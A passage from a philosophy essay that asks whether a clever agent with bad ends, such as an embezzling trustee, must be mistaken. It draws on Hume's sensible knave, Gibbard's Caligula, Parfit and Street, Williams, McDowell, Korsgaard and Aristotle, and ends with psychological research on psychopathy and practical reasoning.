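Even if every reply failed, Aristotle's view would be largely unaffected, because the Desire-as-Belief thesis covers all rational agents and his claim is only about the wise. He describes at length people who judge correctly but want something else. He thinks the wise person's desires agree with her judgments because of her upbringing, whereas the thesis makes such agreement a law of rationality.

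If Lewis's assumptions are correct, a wise person who is unsure whether her client's moving would be good can't keep her desire exactly equal to her credence that it would be as she learns more. But Aristotle never claimed that the two must be equal. His account requires her to want what she judges best and to have no appetites that conflict with that judgment. John Collins proved a related result about a version of the thesis without numbers, but his result, like Lewis's, concerns what rationality requires of everyone. Lewis's argument also needs a credence between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply where the wise person is certain, as she presumably is that it's good to deal justly with people who depend on her.

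Aristotle thinks that there is one truth about the human good and that a person who sees it wants it. The version of anti-Humeanism closest to this is the one Lewis found in Price's equation, on which every rational agent's desires follow a single objective good. Campbell reports that Lewis called this version comparatively simple and unproblematic and did not try to refute it, presumably because he thought it had no real chance of being true.

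The theorem also doesn't decide whether knowing the good and desiring it are one state or two. It concerns whether two quantities can stay equal, and they might fail to whether there is one state or two. Stocker's cases bear on that question more directly, and they make it likely that ordinary moral judgment, at least, can outlast desire. If so, a trustee could keep her judgments and lose her concern, though a Humean might still criticise her. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes a passage from Smith's later work, which says that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. Smith himself holds that someone who judges an act right but isn't moved to do it is practically irrational. That criticism doesn't apply to the embezzler, because he has never judged that he ought to leave the money alone.

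## Whether a capable agent with bad ends must be making a mistake

The embezzler follows his own judgment, so any mistake he makes must be of another kind. Philosophers have looked for other kinds of mistake by imagining agents without the usual faults, such as ignorance and haste. The embezzler closely resembles one of the older examples, from the last section of Hume's second *Enquiry*.

### The sensible knave

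In that section Hume argues that virtue usually pays. People want to be good company, and kindness is pleasant to feel and earns goodwill. He admits one possible exception, justice, by which he mainly means respect for property. A *sensible knave*, where "sensible" means level-headed, knows that society would collapse if nobody respected property, but that one secret theft won't destroy it. The knave accepts honesty as a good general rule and usually follows it, but cheats when cheating is safe and profitable.

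Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, gives the knave's answer to the objection that things would go badly if everyone cheated. Other people won't cheat just because he does, and since he steals in secret he doesn't even set a bad example. His reasoning about consequences therefore looks correct. Hume concedes that it would be hard to find an answer such a man would accept. If the thought of baseness doesn't repel him, he has lost a considerable motive to be virtuous, and we should expect him to behave accordingly.

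Hume then turns to happiness. He says that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation are tempted into going too far, and permanently lose their reputation. Even a knave who is never caught is a dupe, because he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The best pleasures, according to Hume, cost almost nothing. They include conversation, society, study, health, the beauties of nature and, above all, peaceful reflection on one's own conduct.

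The warning about temptation is good advice, and it might apply to the embezzler, whose theft is not moderate. But it counts only against knaves who lack self-control. The argument about pleasure is weaker. A knave can enjoy conversation, study and a walk by the sea as much as anyone, and he has more money. Of the pleasures on the list, he misses only the satisfaction of looking back on honest conduct, which he doesn't want. Pigden notices that Hume's wording allows for this, since Hume says only that an honest man "who feels the importance of them" will cherish such satisfactions. Pigden concludes that, without the rhetoric, Hume's answer to the knave is "none at all".

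Hume very probably knew this. He makes his concession before he mentions peace of mind, and he imagines the honest man, not the knave, discovering that knaves are dupes.

Hume does have an argument that appeals to the knave's own interests. He says that a man who could design his own character would do well to build it on benevolence, because benevolence is agreeable in itself and other people don't envy its success. This might lead a knave to wish he were kinder, but a kind man can still steal. Pigden quotes George Gleig, who wrote on moral philosophy for the *Encyclopedia Britannica* in 1797 and imagined a generous knave who secretly robs a miser and gives some of the money to the poor. Gleig thought only religion could supply an adequate motive for honesty in such a case, and William Paley made a similar complaint. Pigden replies that these critics either assume that knavery is irrational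 or show only that it would be unfortunate if knavery weren't irrational.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), suggests that a knave's mistake may lie in his general disposition rather than in any particular theft. People choose their partners partly by judging their character. Suppose, to simplify, that an honest partnership is worth 30 to each partner, cheating a partner is worth 40, and working alone is worth 10. If possible partners recognise a knave with probability *p* and leave him to work alone, he can expect 40 − 30*p*. When *p* is above 1/3, this is less than the 30 that an honest man gets if people recognise his honesty. So a knave whose character is easy to detect has a reason to become honest. But the argument doesn't apply to a knave who conceals his character well, as the embezzler can.

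Hume may even have underestimated how often vice pays. According to Pigden, Jane Austen saw that rank, charm and good looks can protect people from the consequences of ingratitude and deceit as well as theft. Her Mr Elliot in *Persuasion* refuses to help the widow of a friend who had supported him, and he still lives agreeably. We can't learn from a novel how common such people are, but this one makes it hard to believe they must be unhappy.

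For Hume, the knave's lack of feeling isn't a mistake in his thinking. Hume compares the emperor Nero with Oedipus, who made a mistake of fact because he didn't know that the man he killed was his father. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed, and he knew all the other circumstances too. According to Hume, when we condemn Nero we feel something that flattery and a long habit of crime had stopped him from feeling, rather than noticing a relation that he overlooked. An opponent can answer that Nero failed to see that her being his mother was a reason not to kill her. Hume assumes that once Nero knew all the ordinary facts, there was nothing left for him to know.

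### A coherent Caligula

Knaves want ordinary things and are merely careless about how they get them, but in a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard considered an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to maximise the suffering of others. The real Caligula reigned for less than four years, and one of the officers who killed him was a man he had often mocked. An ideally coherent Caligula would have been polite to his guards, because a longer reign would give him more time to make people suffer.

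This Caligula knows what people love and fear, and he gives up small cruelties to commit larger ones later. As a trustee, he would give no weight to his own welfare and a weight of −1 to his clients'. With the earlier figures for the two trustees, he would value honest management at −100 and embezzling at 90. He would embezzle, as the thief would, but he wouldn't care about the house.

These preferences break no rule of decision theory. We might ask Gibbard's Caligula Anscombe's question, which is what he finds desirable about suffering. He can't answer that he enjoys watching it, because in Gibbard's example he is just as keen on suffering that he will never see. If he has no other answer, Quinn would say that he is like the man who turns on radios, and that his urge gives him no reason to do anything. Hubin would reply that Caligula values suffering and doesn't merely have an urge to cause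 it.

Telling him that suffering is bad for those who suffer won't help either. He already knows this, and it is why he tortures people. He can also agree that his victims have good reason to escape. To prove him mistaken, we would have to show that their suffering gives *him* a reason to stop, even though he cares about nothing that stopping would serve.

Caligula is a clearer test than the embezzler of whether a capable agent with bad ends must be making a mistake, because the embezzler may still have some good values, such as love for his sister. Caligula is less useful for the other questions. Gibbard stipulates that he is ideally coherent, which guarantees that his attitudes fit together but not that he is any good at torturing people. If we also stipulate that he is brilliant at it, we are assuming, not showing, that such ability can exist without any good values. Being able to describe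 him in one sentence is weak evidence that anyone could fill in the details.

### Agony on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a man who harms only himself, which makes the case less frightening but more troubling for Humeans. He cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that the names of days are a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone.

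Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational in itself. The man draws an arbitrary line, since the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. If Parfit is right, somebody can be well informed and good at finding means but still make a mistake of reason about his ends. That would remove the main Humean ground for denying that Caligula or the embezzler makes such a mistake, though it would not prove that either does.

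Hume argues that reason can never account for our ultimate ends. If we ask a man why he exercises, he says he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants health, he says sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thinks it would be absurd to demand one. Parfit's man could give the same answers until the last question, and then say that he hates pain on any day except a future Tuesday. Hume's argument gives us no more grounds to demand a reason for this than for hating pain on every day. Parfit believes that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, so the man ignores a reason when he doesn't care about agony on a future Tuesday.

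Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes. She argues that Parfit's man seems irrational only until we describe him in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical post on a philosophy blog, reports that she distinguishes two interpretations. On one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged on Monday. On Monday he might have to hire a nurse to lock the door to make sure that he suffers on Tuesday. If this seems irrational, a Humean can explain why, since the man keeps trying to undo his own plans.

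On the other interpretation, he is just as indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the knife, but it doesn't bother him. Some patients who take morphine similarly say that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. If the man knows he will feel like this on Tuesdays, it is sensible for him to have his operations then.

Street says the same about Caligula. Once we really imagine him as coherent, with no regrets and no wish for anyone's affection, the charge of irrationality is no longer convincing. We still oppose him, and we can lock him up without first finding a mistake in his reasoning.

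Street's defence is much more convincing for a man who doesn't mind his Tuesday pain than for Parfit's original man, who does. The original man knows on Monday that he will scream on Tuesday, but he disregards this, much as the embezzler disregards his clients' poverty. Street can treat the original man and the embezzler alike by saying that neither need be making a mistake. Parfit can also treat them alike, by saying that pain gives a reason for concern whoever feels it and whenever it comes. He used this argument against people who think imprudence is irrational but selfishness is not.

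A harder case for Street would be a man who is in agony on Tuesday, just as anyone would be, but even then agrees with his earlier choice. She could reply that ordinary suffering already includes being strongly against what is happening, so his judgment conflicts with another of his own attitudes. This reply is fair if agony always includes such an attitude, but it makes her defence depend on a theory of pain. It also can't be extended to Caligula, because he isn't the one in pain.

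Another difficulty for her position is that if our reasons depend on our attitudes, we would have had Caligula's reasons had we started with his attitudes. Street accepts this, and her subtitle ends with "the contingency of what matters". Her more detailed description of Caligula won't persuade people who find this implication incredible.

### The husband who doesn't care

Williams's *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989) describes a much more familiar agent, a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife. He replies that he doesn't care, and he means it. Nothing in his motivational set would lead him to treat her better, however well he deliberated.

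Williams is willing to call the man ungrateful, selfish and brutal. But on Williams's account of reasons, the man has no reason to be nicer, and calling him irrational would be a bluff.

Few husbands are this hard-hearted, and Williams uses this fact to explain how blame can work. Most people want the respect of at least some people they respect. When we blame a man by telling him that he had a reason to act differently, we may be treating him as if he already had that reason, and his wish for our respect may then give him one. The husband in the example doesn't care about anyone's respect either, so blame won't work on him.

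In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), McDowell rejects Williams's assumption that a person can come to see an external reason only by deliberating. A girl whose parents bring her up well comes to see other people's distress as a reason to help, but she doesn't work this out from her earlier desires. For McDowell, the important point is that she now sees the situation correctly. An adult who had missed this kind of upbringing might need something like a conversion. So the husband could have a reason to be nicer to his wife even if no argument from his present desires could bring him to see it.

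Learning to hear music makes this more plausible. Someone who has never listened to a fugue may hear only a muddle. No argument from his present tastes will change that, but after enough practice he may hear four separate voices that were there all along, and he can check them against the score. The husband can already describe his wife's unhappiness in detail. If he came to care about it, we would have nothing like a score to check whether he had discovered a reason or had simply changed.

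Williams objected, in a reply published the same year, that what a wise person would do is often a bad guide to what someone else has reason to do. A temperate man can safely go to a party where there is plenty to drink, but a man who knows he can't stop after one glass has a good reason to stay at home. This is true, but it does little to settle the husband's case. If he has a violent temper, he may have reason to leave the room when a wiser man would stay and talk, but that reason would still be his wife's safety, which he doesn't care about either.

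McDowell and Williams agree on more than it seems. McDowell thinks someone can believe in external reasons without calling the husband irrational, and he agrees that argument may never persuade him. But unlike Williams, McDowell thinks the husband is missing something.

### What a Mafioso is committed to

Korsgaard's account is more promising than McDowell's because she looks for the mistake among the wrongdoer's own commitments. She holds that our obligations come from our *practical identities*, the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being someone's mother or a member of a profession. A teacher who sold marks could no longer think of herself as a teacher in the sense that matters to her.

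In a commentary printed with Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), G. A. Cohen tested the view that obligations come from practical identities. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who sees no value in keeping promises or relieving suffering for their own sake, but lives by a code of strength and honour. Sometimes the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away. He forces himself to do it because otherwise he would lose his sense of who he is. On the view Cohen was testing, the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to do it.

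Korsgaard accepts that he has an obligation of a kind, since he would be failing by a standard that he really endorses. But she argues that a deeper obligation requires him to give up the role:

1. The Mafioso has reasons that come from his identity as a man of honour.
2. He can ask why he should go on being a man of honour, and the code can't settle this by itself.
3. He needs some such identity because he is a reflective being, who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this his *humanity*.
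4. So when he treats his code as a source of reasons, he is valuing his own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so he can't value his own humanity without valuing everyone's.
6. So he can't consistently treat other people as his code requires.

The move from the third step to the fourth is already doubtful. The Mafioso also needs a working liver to act for reasons, but it doesn't follow that he values livers for their own sake. Korsgaard can answer that his humanity is different, because it is his capacity to endorse the code, and without his endorsement the code would have no authority over him. But the Mafioso would probably reply that honour gives him whatever worth he has, and that a reflective man without honour is worth nothing. He may be wrong, but he isn't obviously contradicting himself.

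The fifth step has to take him from his own humanity to everyone's. Korsgaard supports it partly with Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language which only one person could understand. She thinks that reasons, like meanings, can't be private. But a reason can be public in the sense that everyone understands it, even if not everyone shares it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to attack her king, but this doesn't give her any reason to help him. The Mafioso can understand in the same way why his victim wants to live.

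Korsgaard also asks you to imagine tormenting a stranger, who says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She says you would resent it, not just dislike it. To resent it is to think that your tormentor has a reason to stop, and that reason would come from your being human. But the stranger is human too, so you have the same reason to stop.

This argument works against anyone who feels that kind of resentment. Suppose a builder overcharges the embezzler for repairs to the house by the sea. If the embezzler thinks the builder had a reason not to cheat him, whatever the builder wanted, then he must explain why he had no such reason not to embezzle, and he might not be able to. But he may only be annoyed that the builder is a better thief. Similarly, the Mafioso may regard a rival who shoots at him as an enemy, not as someone who wrongs him. He will resent a traitor in his own family,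 but because the traitor broke the code, and resenting that doesn't commit him to any view about the humanity of strangers.

So Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that anyone who values their own humanity must value everyone's. She may still be right about most actual gangsters, who would probably think that a stranger who hurt their children had wronged them. Their own attitudes conflict, but that depends on what they happen to feel, and her conclusion was supposed to hold for every agent who acts for reasons.

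### Aristotle's two pictures of the wicked

Aristotle thinks a wicked man starts from a false view of what is best, so he can call him mistaken without finding a contradiction in his commitments. But he describes wicked people as deeply divided in one place and as free of conflict in another. If they are always divided, no human being could have the psychology of Caligula or the unrepentant embezzler.

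Book VII describes the vicious person as undivided, and Annas (2023) still uses this description to distinguish vicious people from incontinent ones. Aristotle writes there that the intemperate person thinks he should pursue bodily pleasures and stands by his choice, so he has no regrets and is therefore incurable. In passages translated in Solis's *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. He adds that vice is unaware of itself.

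In IX.4, however, Aristotle says that bad people want one thing and have an appetite for another. They look for company, because when they are alone they remember what they have done and expect to do it again. Parts of their soul pull in different directions, as if to tear them apart. Some who have committed terrible crimes come to hate life and kill themselves. He ends by saying that bad people are full of regret.

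Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, thinks that the two descriptions are inconsistent, but forgivably so. Most scholars try to reconcile them. Brickhouse (2003), in *Does Aristotle Have a Consistent Account of Vice?*, argues that they belong to different stages of a wicked life. A pleasure-seeker begins with a plan and the discipline to follow it, but indulgence strengthens his appetites until they disrupt the plan. Solis objects that a life could equally well go from early confusion to efficient vice. He also doubts that a man who can't bear to be alone with his memories is merely sorry that he wasn't more disciplined.

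Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, argues that only the divided picture is Aristotle's. On his reading, vicious people have no settled idea of what is good. They pursue whatever seems pleasant, and when they fall ill they decide that health is the most important thing. They regret what they did because it turned out badly for them, not because it was wrong. In most translations of Book VII, the intemperate person thinks that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand, which sounds like a principle. Müller prefers to say that the intemperate person is always thinking that one should pursue it, and so simply makes the same judgment each time. This fits the Greek, but it is harder to reconcile with Aristotle's comparison of the wicked person to a city that has bad laws and uses them, which suggests that the wicked person has stable principles.

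Karen Nielsen agrees that wicked people regret the results of what they do and not the wrong itself. *Vice in ancient philosophy* (2025), a review of her book of the same name, explains that on her account a wicked person's life fails even by his own false standard. She thinks that human appetite tends towards *pleonexia*, the desire for more than one has and for what others have because they have it. Someone who lives for such desires can never be satisfied. This would be a serious problem for a trustee who compared his house with his neighbours', but it is less clear why it must affect one who wants only a modest house and a quiet life.

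Solis's own solution is that Aristotle is describing different people, whom he illustrates with two imaginary pleasure-seekers. Igor, the incurable man of Book VII, has never met anyone who might have made him doubt his way of life, and his beliefs and desires about the good all fit together. Connor, the curable man of IX.4, once spent some time in a country where people lived moderately, and he came to admire them. He returned to his old habits at home but kept a faint wish for moderation, which is too weak to change what he does but strong enough to make him disgusted with himself. Solis supports this reading with IX.3, where Aristotle says that we should help a friend who has become bad if he can still reform, and end the friendship only if he is incurable.

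That passage shows that Aristotle recognised the distinction, though in IX.4 he writes about bad people in general and never says he means only the curable ones. If Solis is right, Aristotle's account allows vice to be stable and unified. This result is uncomfortable because Igor is worse than Connor but suffers less. Aristotle ends IX.4 by urging us to avoid vice because it makes people miserable, and that argument would give Igor no reason to change.

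Even Müller's reading allows for an efficient villain. Müller says that a vicious man can be as clever as anybody and can run a Ponzi scheme for years. What he lacks is a reasoned commitment to his goals, so he will keep to them only as long as they please him. With great luck, they might please him all his life. Müller thinks that a villain with real principles is more like a self-controlled person in reverse, who has to suppress his natural sympathy to do harm. The embezzler doesn't fit this description, since he has no sympathy for his clients to suppress. He is either Igor or one of Müller's lucky men, depending on whether he has ever thought seriously about why leisure is worth so much.

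These readings affect whether the villain could find out for himself that his view of the best life is false, but not Aristotle's reason for saying that he isn't wise. Regret would give Connor some evidence that he is wrong about how to live. Igor has no such evidence, so Aristotle's charge against him depends entirely on the earlier argument that there is a truth about the human good.

### Which disagreements are about a word

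None of these philosophers denies that a clever agent with bad ends could exist. Their main disagreement about existence is whether human beings could be wholehearted and contented in their wickedness. Nielsen denies that they could, while Aristotle, as Solis reads him, allows it.

Humeans and Aristotelians disagree much more about whether such an agent must be making a mistake, but they may just be using the word "rational" differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing for this by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

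| Agent | The alleged mistake | What the two sides still dispute without the word "rational" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible knave | He misjudges what will make him happy | Whether secret cheating really makes people unhappy, in this life or another |
| Coherent Caligula | He ignores the reason that others' suffering gives him | Whether there are reasons that don't depend on the agent's attitudes |
| Man indifferent to future Tuesdays | He ignores the reason that his own agony gives him | The same, and whether pain that he doesn't mind is agony |
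| Cruel husband | He doesn't see that his wife's unhappiness is a reason | Whether there is anything for him to see |
| Mafioso | His own commitments conflict | Whether valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's |
| Aristotle's unregretting villain | He has a false view of the best life | Whether there is a true view |

Some of the argument does disappear. Williams spends much of his effort denying that the husband is irrational, but McDowell never needed to claim that he is. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), calls people irrational only when their attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons, but he still thinks a person can fail to see a reason he has. When Scanlon denies that a villain is irrational, he means only that the villain has no such conflict, so a Humean should not count him as an ally. Hume and Gleig, on the other hand, seem to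 mean much the same by a sensible course of action, one that serves a man's long-term interests, but they disagree about whether God will punish the knave.

The other disputes would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "irrational". Parfit and Street would still disagree about whether agony gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it, and Aristotle and Hume would still disagree about the best life. Korsgaard and Cohen would still disagree about whether her argument is valid. She seems to be the only one of these critics who promised to identify a mistake that the wrongdoer could discover from his own commitments. Since her argument fails for a sufficiently consistent Mafioso, anyone who thinks such a Mafioso is mistaken has to appeal to reasons or values that he may never recognise.

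The examples are least helpful on the skill question, because their inventors stipulate how much the agents know and how well they plan. McDowell and Williams can both accept every detail of the husband's story, but McDowell would say that he lacks an ability to see what matters, and Williams would say that he lacks only a concern. Caligula has to understand grief well enough to cause as much of it as possible. Whether anyone could learn that much about other people without ever having cared for one of them depends on how minds develop, which can't be settled by stipulation.

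## What psychology shows about capable people who lack good values

A philosopher can stipulate that Caligula understands grief without ever having cared for anybody, but psychologists have to study real people. The two accounts lead us to expect different things of people who lack moral concern. On the Humean account, some of them should be fully competent in practical matters, because a person can be indifferent to others and manage everything else well. An Aristotelian expects them to miss some of the reasons that others see, and may also expect them to run their own lives badly, because on this view moral concern is part of the ability to deliberate about how to live.

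Neither prediction is strict. The Humean account is about what reason requires, so finding that callous people are usually incompetent wouldn't refute it. Aristotle accepts that bad people can be clever, so one efficient embezzler wouldn't refute him either. But evidence could still show whether coldness towards others regularly comes with some other deficit.

### Who counts as a psychopath

Philosophers mostly look for such people among psychopaths. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Psychopaths usually have no delusions and no obvious intellectual impairment, and few are sadists like those in popular films.

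The usual diagnostic tool for psychopathy is the revised Psychopathy Checklist, or PCL-R. An assessor interviews the person, reads his institutional records and rates him 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items. The maximum score is 40, the usual threshold is 30, and Wonderly puts the average person at about 4. Fewer than 1 per cent of people reach the threshold, but *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 15 to 25 per cent for prisoners.

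Eight of the items concern how a person treats others and what he feels, such as charm, lying and callousness. Ten concern an unsettled or criminal way of life, such as impulsivity, early behaviour problems and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Two belong to neither group. If the embezzler scored the maximum of 16 on the first group and 4 on the two ungrouped items, he would have 20 points and need 10 more from the second group. A patient man with no criminal record would get very few of those, so he would not count as a psychopath.

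The checklist therefore makes some of the evidence circular. A lack of realistic goals counts towards the diagnosis, so people who receive it can be expected to plan badly. Most samples also come from prisons and secure hospitals, so they leave out people such as embezzlers who were never caught.

In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 corporate professionals. Those with more psychopathic traits got better ratings at work for communication and strategic thinking, but worse ones for management skills and overall accomplishments. We would expect roughly this pattern from people who are good at making an impression, and the ratings don't show whether they were good strategists or only sounded like it.

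Some critics doubt that the diagnosis identifies people without a conscience. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed the research on people with high PCL-R scores and found little support for the belief that they are uniquely dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. Jalava and Griffiths had earlier complained that philosophers pick the findings that suit their theories from a literature with very mixed results. That complaint is fair for much of the debate about the next experiment.

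### Telling moral rules from other rules

Elliot Turiel devised a task in which children hear about various kinds of bad behaviour and say whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but say that pulling someone's hair is wrong even then. They seem to understand that some rules depend on authority and others on what happens to the victim.

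In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not reliably separate the two kinds of rule, and tended to say that every transgression would be wrong whatever the authorities said. If they had no idea why hurting people matters, we might expect the reverse, that they would treat hair-pulling like talking in class, as wrong only because somebody has forbidden it. Blair suggested that they hoped for release and so wanted to seem reformed. But Levy notes that other philosophers take the same answers to show that for psychopaths all rules are moral.

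Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify those acts. This was meant to stop prisoners from trying to seem reformed by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he identified the wrong acts.

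This may be weaker evidence than it looks that psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from others. Levy points out that the new task was easier, because it told the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group. The question was also different, since Blair asked the patients for their own view, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues in effect asked prisoners to predict what most people think. An anthropologist can predict very accurately which acts a community will call wrong without agreeing that any of them are. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, as we would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. He also reports that prisoners with higher scores for callousness and shallow feeling did somewhat worse, although the total psychopathy score made no difference.

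A person with little concern for others can probably learn which acts kind people will call kind, as the argument about McDowell's outsider suggested. Levy doubts that such a person has moral knowledge, because knowing something requires believing it, and he predicts that psychopaths would deny that rules against causing distress bind them if they had no reason to make a good impression. A Humean can accept all this and still say that the embezzler knows the rules and doesn't care about them.

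Other studies have tried to separate what people know about society's standards from the standards they hold themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some Americans said whether they personally found the actions in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits answered differently from the rest. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students considered dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save many. Those with more psychopathic traits gave different answers about what they would do, but not about what was acceptable. That fits the Humean account better, though what people imagine they would do in such a dilemma is poor evidence of their motives.

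Standard dilemmas may also test the wrong thing. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that a person can answer them by applying abstract principles, without responding to anyone's distress. When the researchers asked members of the public about causing fear in others, psychopathic traits did affect the answers. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high PCL-R score who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, since he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. Levy mentions a similar pattern in studies of several kinds of moral rule, where psychopaths scored lower on harm and fairness but close to normal on authority, loyalty and purity.

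These results give the Aristotelian some support, because the people with the least concern for others do seem to understand a little less, particularly about victims. But the gap is small, it appears only with some wordings of the question, and a fairly intelligent person can compensate for much of it. The embezzler, for example, needs to know only what he already knows, that his clients would be frightened of poverty.

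### Whether reason is impaired as well as feeling

Philosophers have used psychopaths mainly to argue about moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Shaun Nichols, whose argument Wonderly sets out, thinks psychopaths are a serious problem for this view. They do well on intelligence tests and find effective means to their ends, but they did badly on Blair's task, which very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities do well on. Since psychopaths have abnormal emotions, Nichols concludes that their moral failure comes from defective feeling rather than defective reason. He thinks a core moral judgment combines a rule against harming others with an emotional response to suffering, and that psychopaths lack this response.

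Nichols's argument relies heavily on Blair's task, so it is weaker if psychopaths can pass a modified version. But without the task, Nichols could still say that psychopaths reason well and behave terribly.

Rationalists reply that psychopaths don't reason well. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reason is impaired. They overestimate their abilities, attend to too little, and persist in behaviour that is no longer rewarded. Wonderly explains that, for Maibom, these faults make it harder for psychopaths to take the means to their ends, to anticipate the consequences of what they intend, and to ask the Kantian question of whether everyone could act as they do.

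Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, gives a similar answer. A psychopath may decide in the morning to become a professional athlete and in the afternoon to become a doctor, with no talent or training for either and no plan to acquire them. Kennett also points to psychopaths who use means out of all proportion to their ends. In a case from the psychologist Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant.

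This man was stupid as well as brutal, since he risked years in prison to save himself a short walk. If most psychopaths are like him, they are not capable people with bad values, and their cases can't show that practical competence survives the loss of moral concern. But Kennett's reply supports the rationalist less than it seems to. A man can be both callous and reckless without being callous *because* he is reckless. The thief in the earlier example plans years ahead, and nothing Kennett says about short-term thinking explains his theft.

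Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti doubt that psychopaths are bad at means-end reasoning, even in the laboratory. On their reading of the experiments, psychopaths sometimes fail to take in information, and so don't know about a means that would serve them. Someone who misses the sign for the short route isn't irrational when he takes the long one. Their reading is plausible for some tasks, but a person who keeps missing the same kind of information has a practical defect, whether or not we call it irrationality.

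Watson (2013), in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, offers the most interesting version of the rationalist reply, because he tries to explain why disregard for others and disregard for oneself go together. He observes that psychopaths, though people call them egocentric, seem to be as careless of themselves as of others. He explores the hypothesis that they can't take critical distance from their own impulses. Most of us can want a drink and ask whether having one is a good idea. Someone who couldn't ask this would have no use for the thought that drinking would hurt his child, or that it would hurt him tomorrow. According to Wonderly, Watson connects this with an inability to value things, where valuing something includes having standards for criticising and correcting oneself.

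Kennett and Steve Matthews suggest a more specific cause. They think psychopaths have trouble with *mental time travel*, which is imagining one's own past and future from the inside. Levy uses this to argue that psychopaths don't fully grasp what a person is. If a man has little sense of his own life beyond the present, he may not see that the stranger he injures had plans for next year.

If either suggestion were right about everyone who lacks moral concern, it would strongly support the Aristotelian account. Indifference to others would be one symptom of a general inability to guide one's life by what matters. This could be tested, because anyone with the moral failure should also have the prudential one. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* makes this prediction explicitly. It argues that governing oneself rationally requires the capacity to understand moral considerations, so anyone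 who truly lacks that capacity should have wider defects of reason.

### Planning and learning from punishment

Psychologists have tested planning with puzzles, usually ones that involve building a tower in as few moves as possible. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 811 prisoners such a puzzle, along with several verbal tests. No group of psychopathic traits predicted how well a man planned. Prisoners who scored higher for charm, lying and manipulation did slightly better on the verbal tests, including one on explaining proverbs. Those with longer histories of antisocial behaviour did slightly worse at suppressing an automatic response. Even the strongest statistical model explained less than 7 per cent of the differences between the men.

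Burghart and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, which pooled 50 studies with 5,694 participants. Psychopathy was associated with small deficits in planning and self-restraint, but these were specific to its impulsive and antisocial traits. People who scored high for its interpersonal and emotional traits showed no such deficits, and sometimes did better than average.

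This is a problem for the idea of a shared root. Watson's hypothesis fits the syndrome as a whole, but one part of it, coldness towards others, doesn't seem to come with poor planning. A person with the coldness but not the impulsivity would be much like the embezzler.

The separation isn't perfect. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* tested 214 men and found, as we would expect, that those with an impulsive lifestyle spent less time thinking before they began a tower puzzle, which tests planning. But callous men also used less efficient strategies in a test of spatial memory. The puzzle takes only a few minutes, so it is at best weak evidence of whether someone can plan a retirement, and it doesn't test whether the retirement he planned would be a good one.

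Learning from punishment may be a better place to look for a shared root. A child who feels little when others cry or when her parents are angry has less to learn from either. Jesse Prinz, who thinks that moral judgments require emotions, uses this to explain why psychopaths fail to become moral. Maibom replies that if psychopaths don't learn from punishment, they lack an ability to learn, which is an ability of reason even if it depends on feeling.

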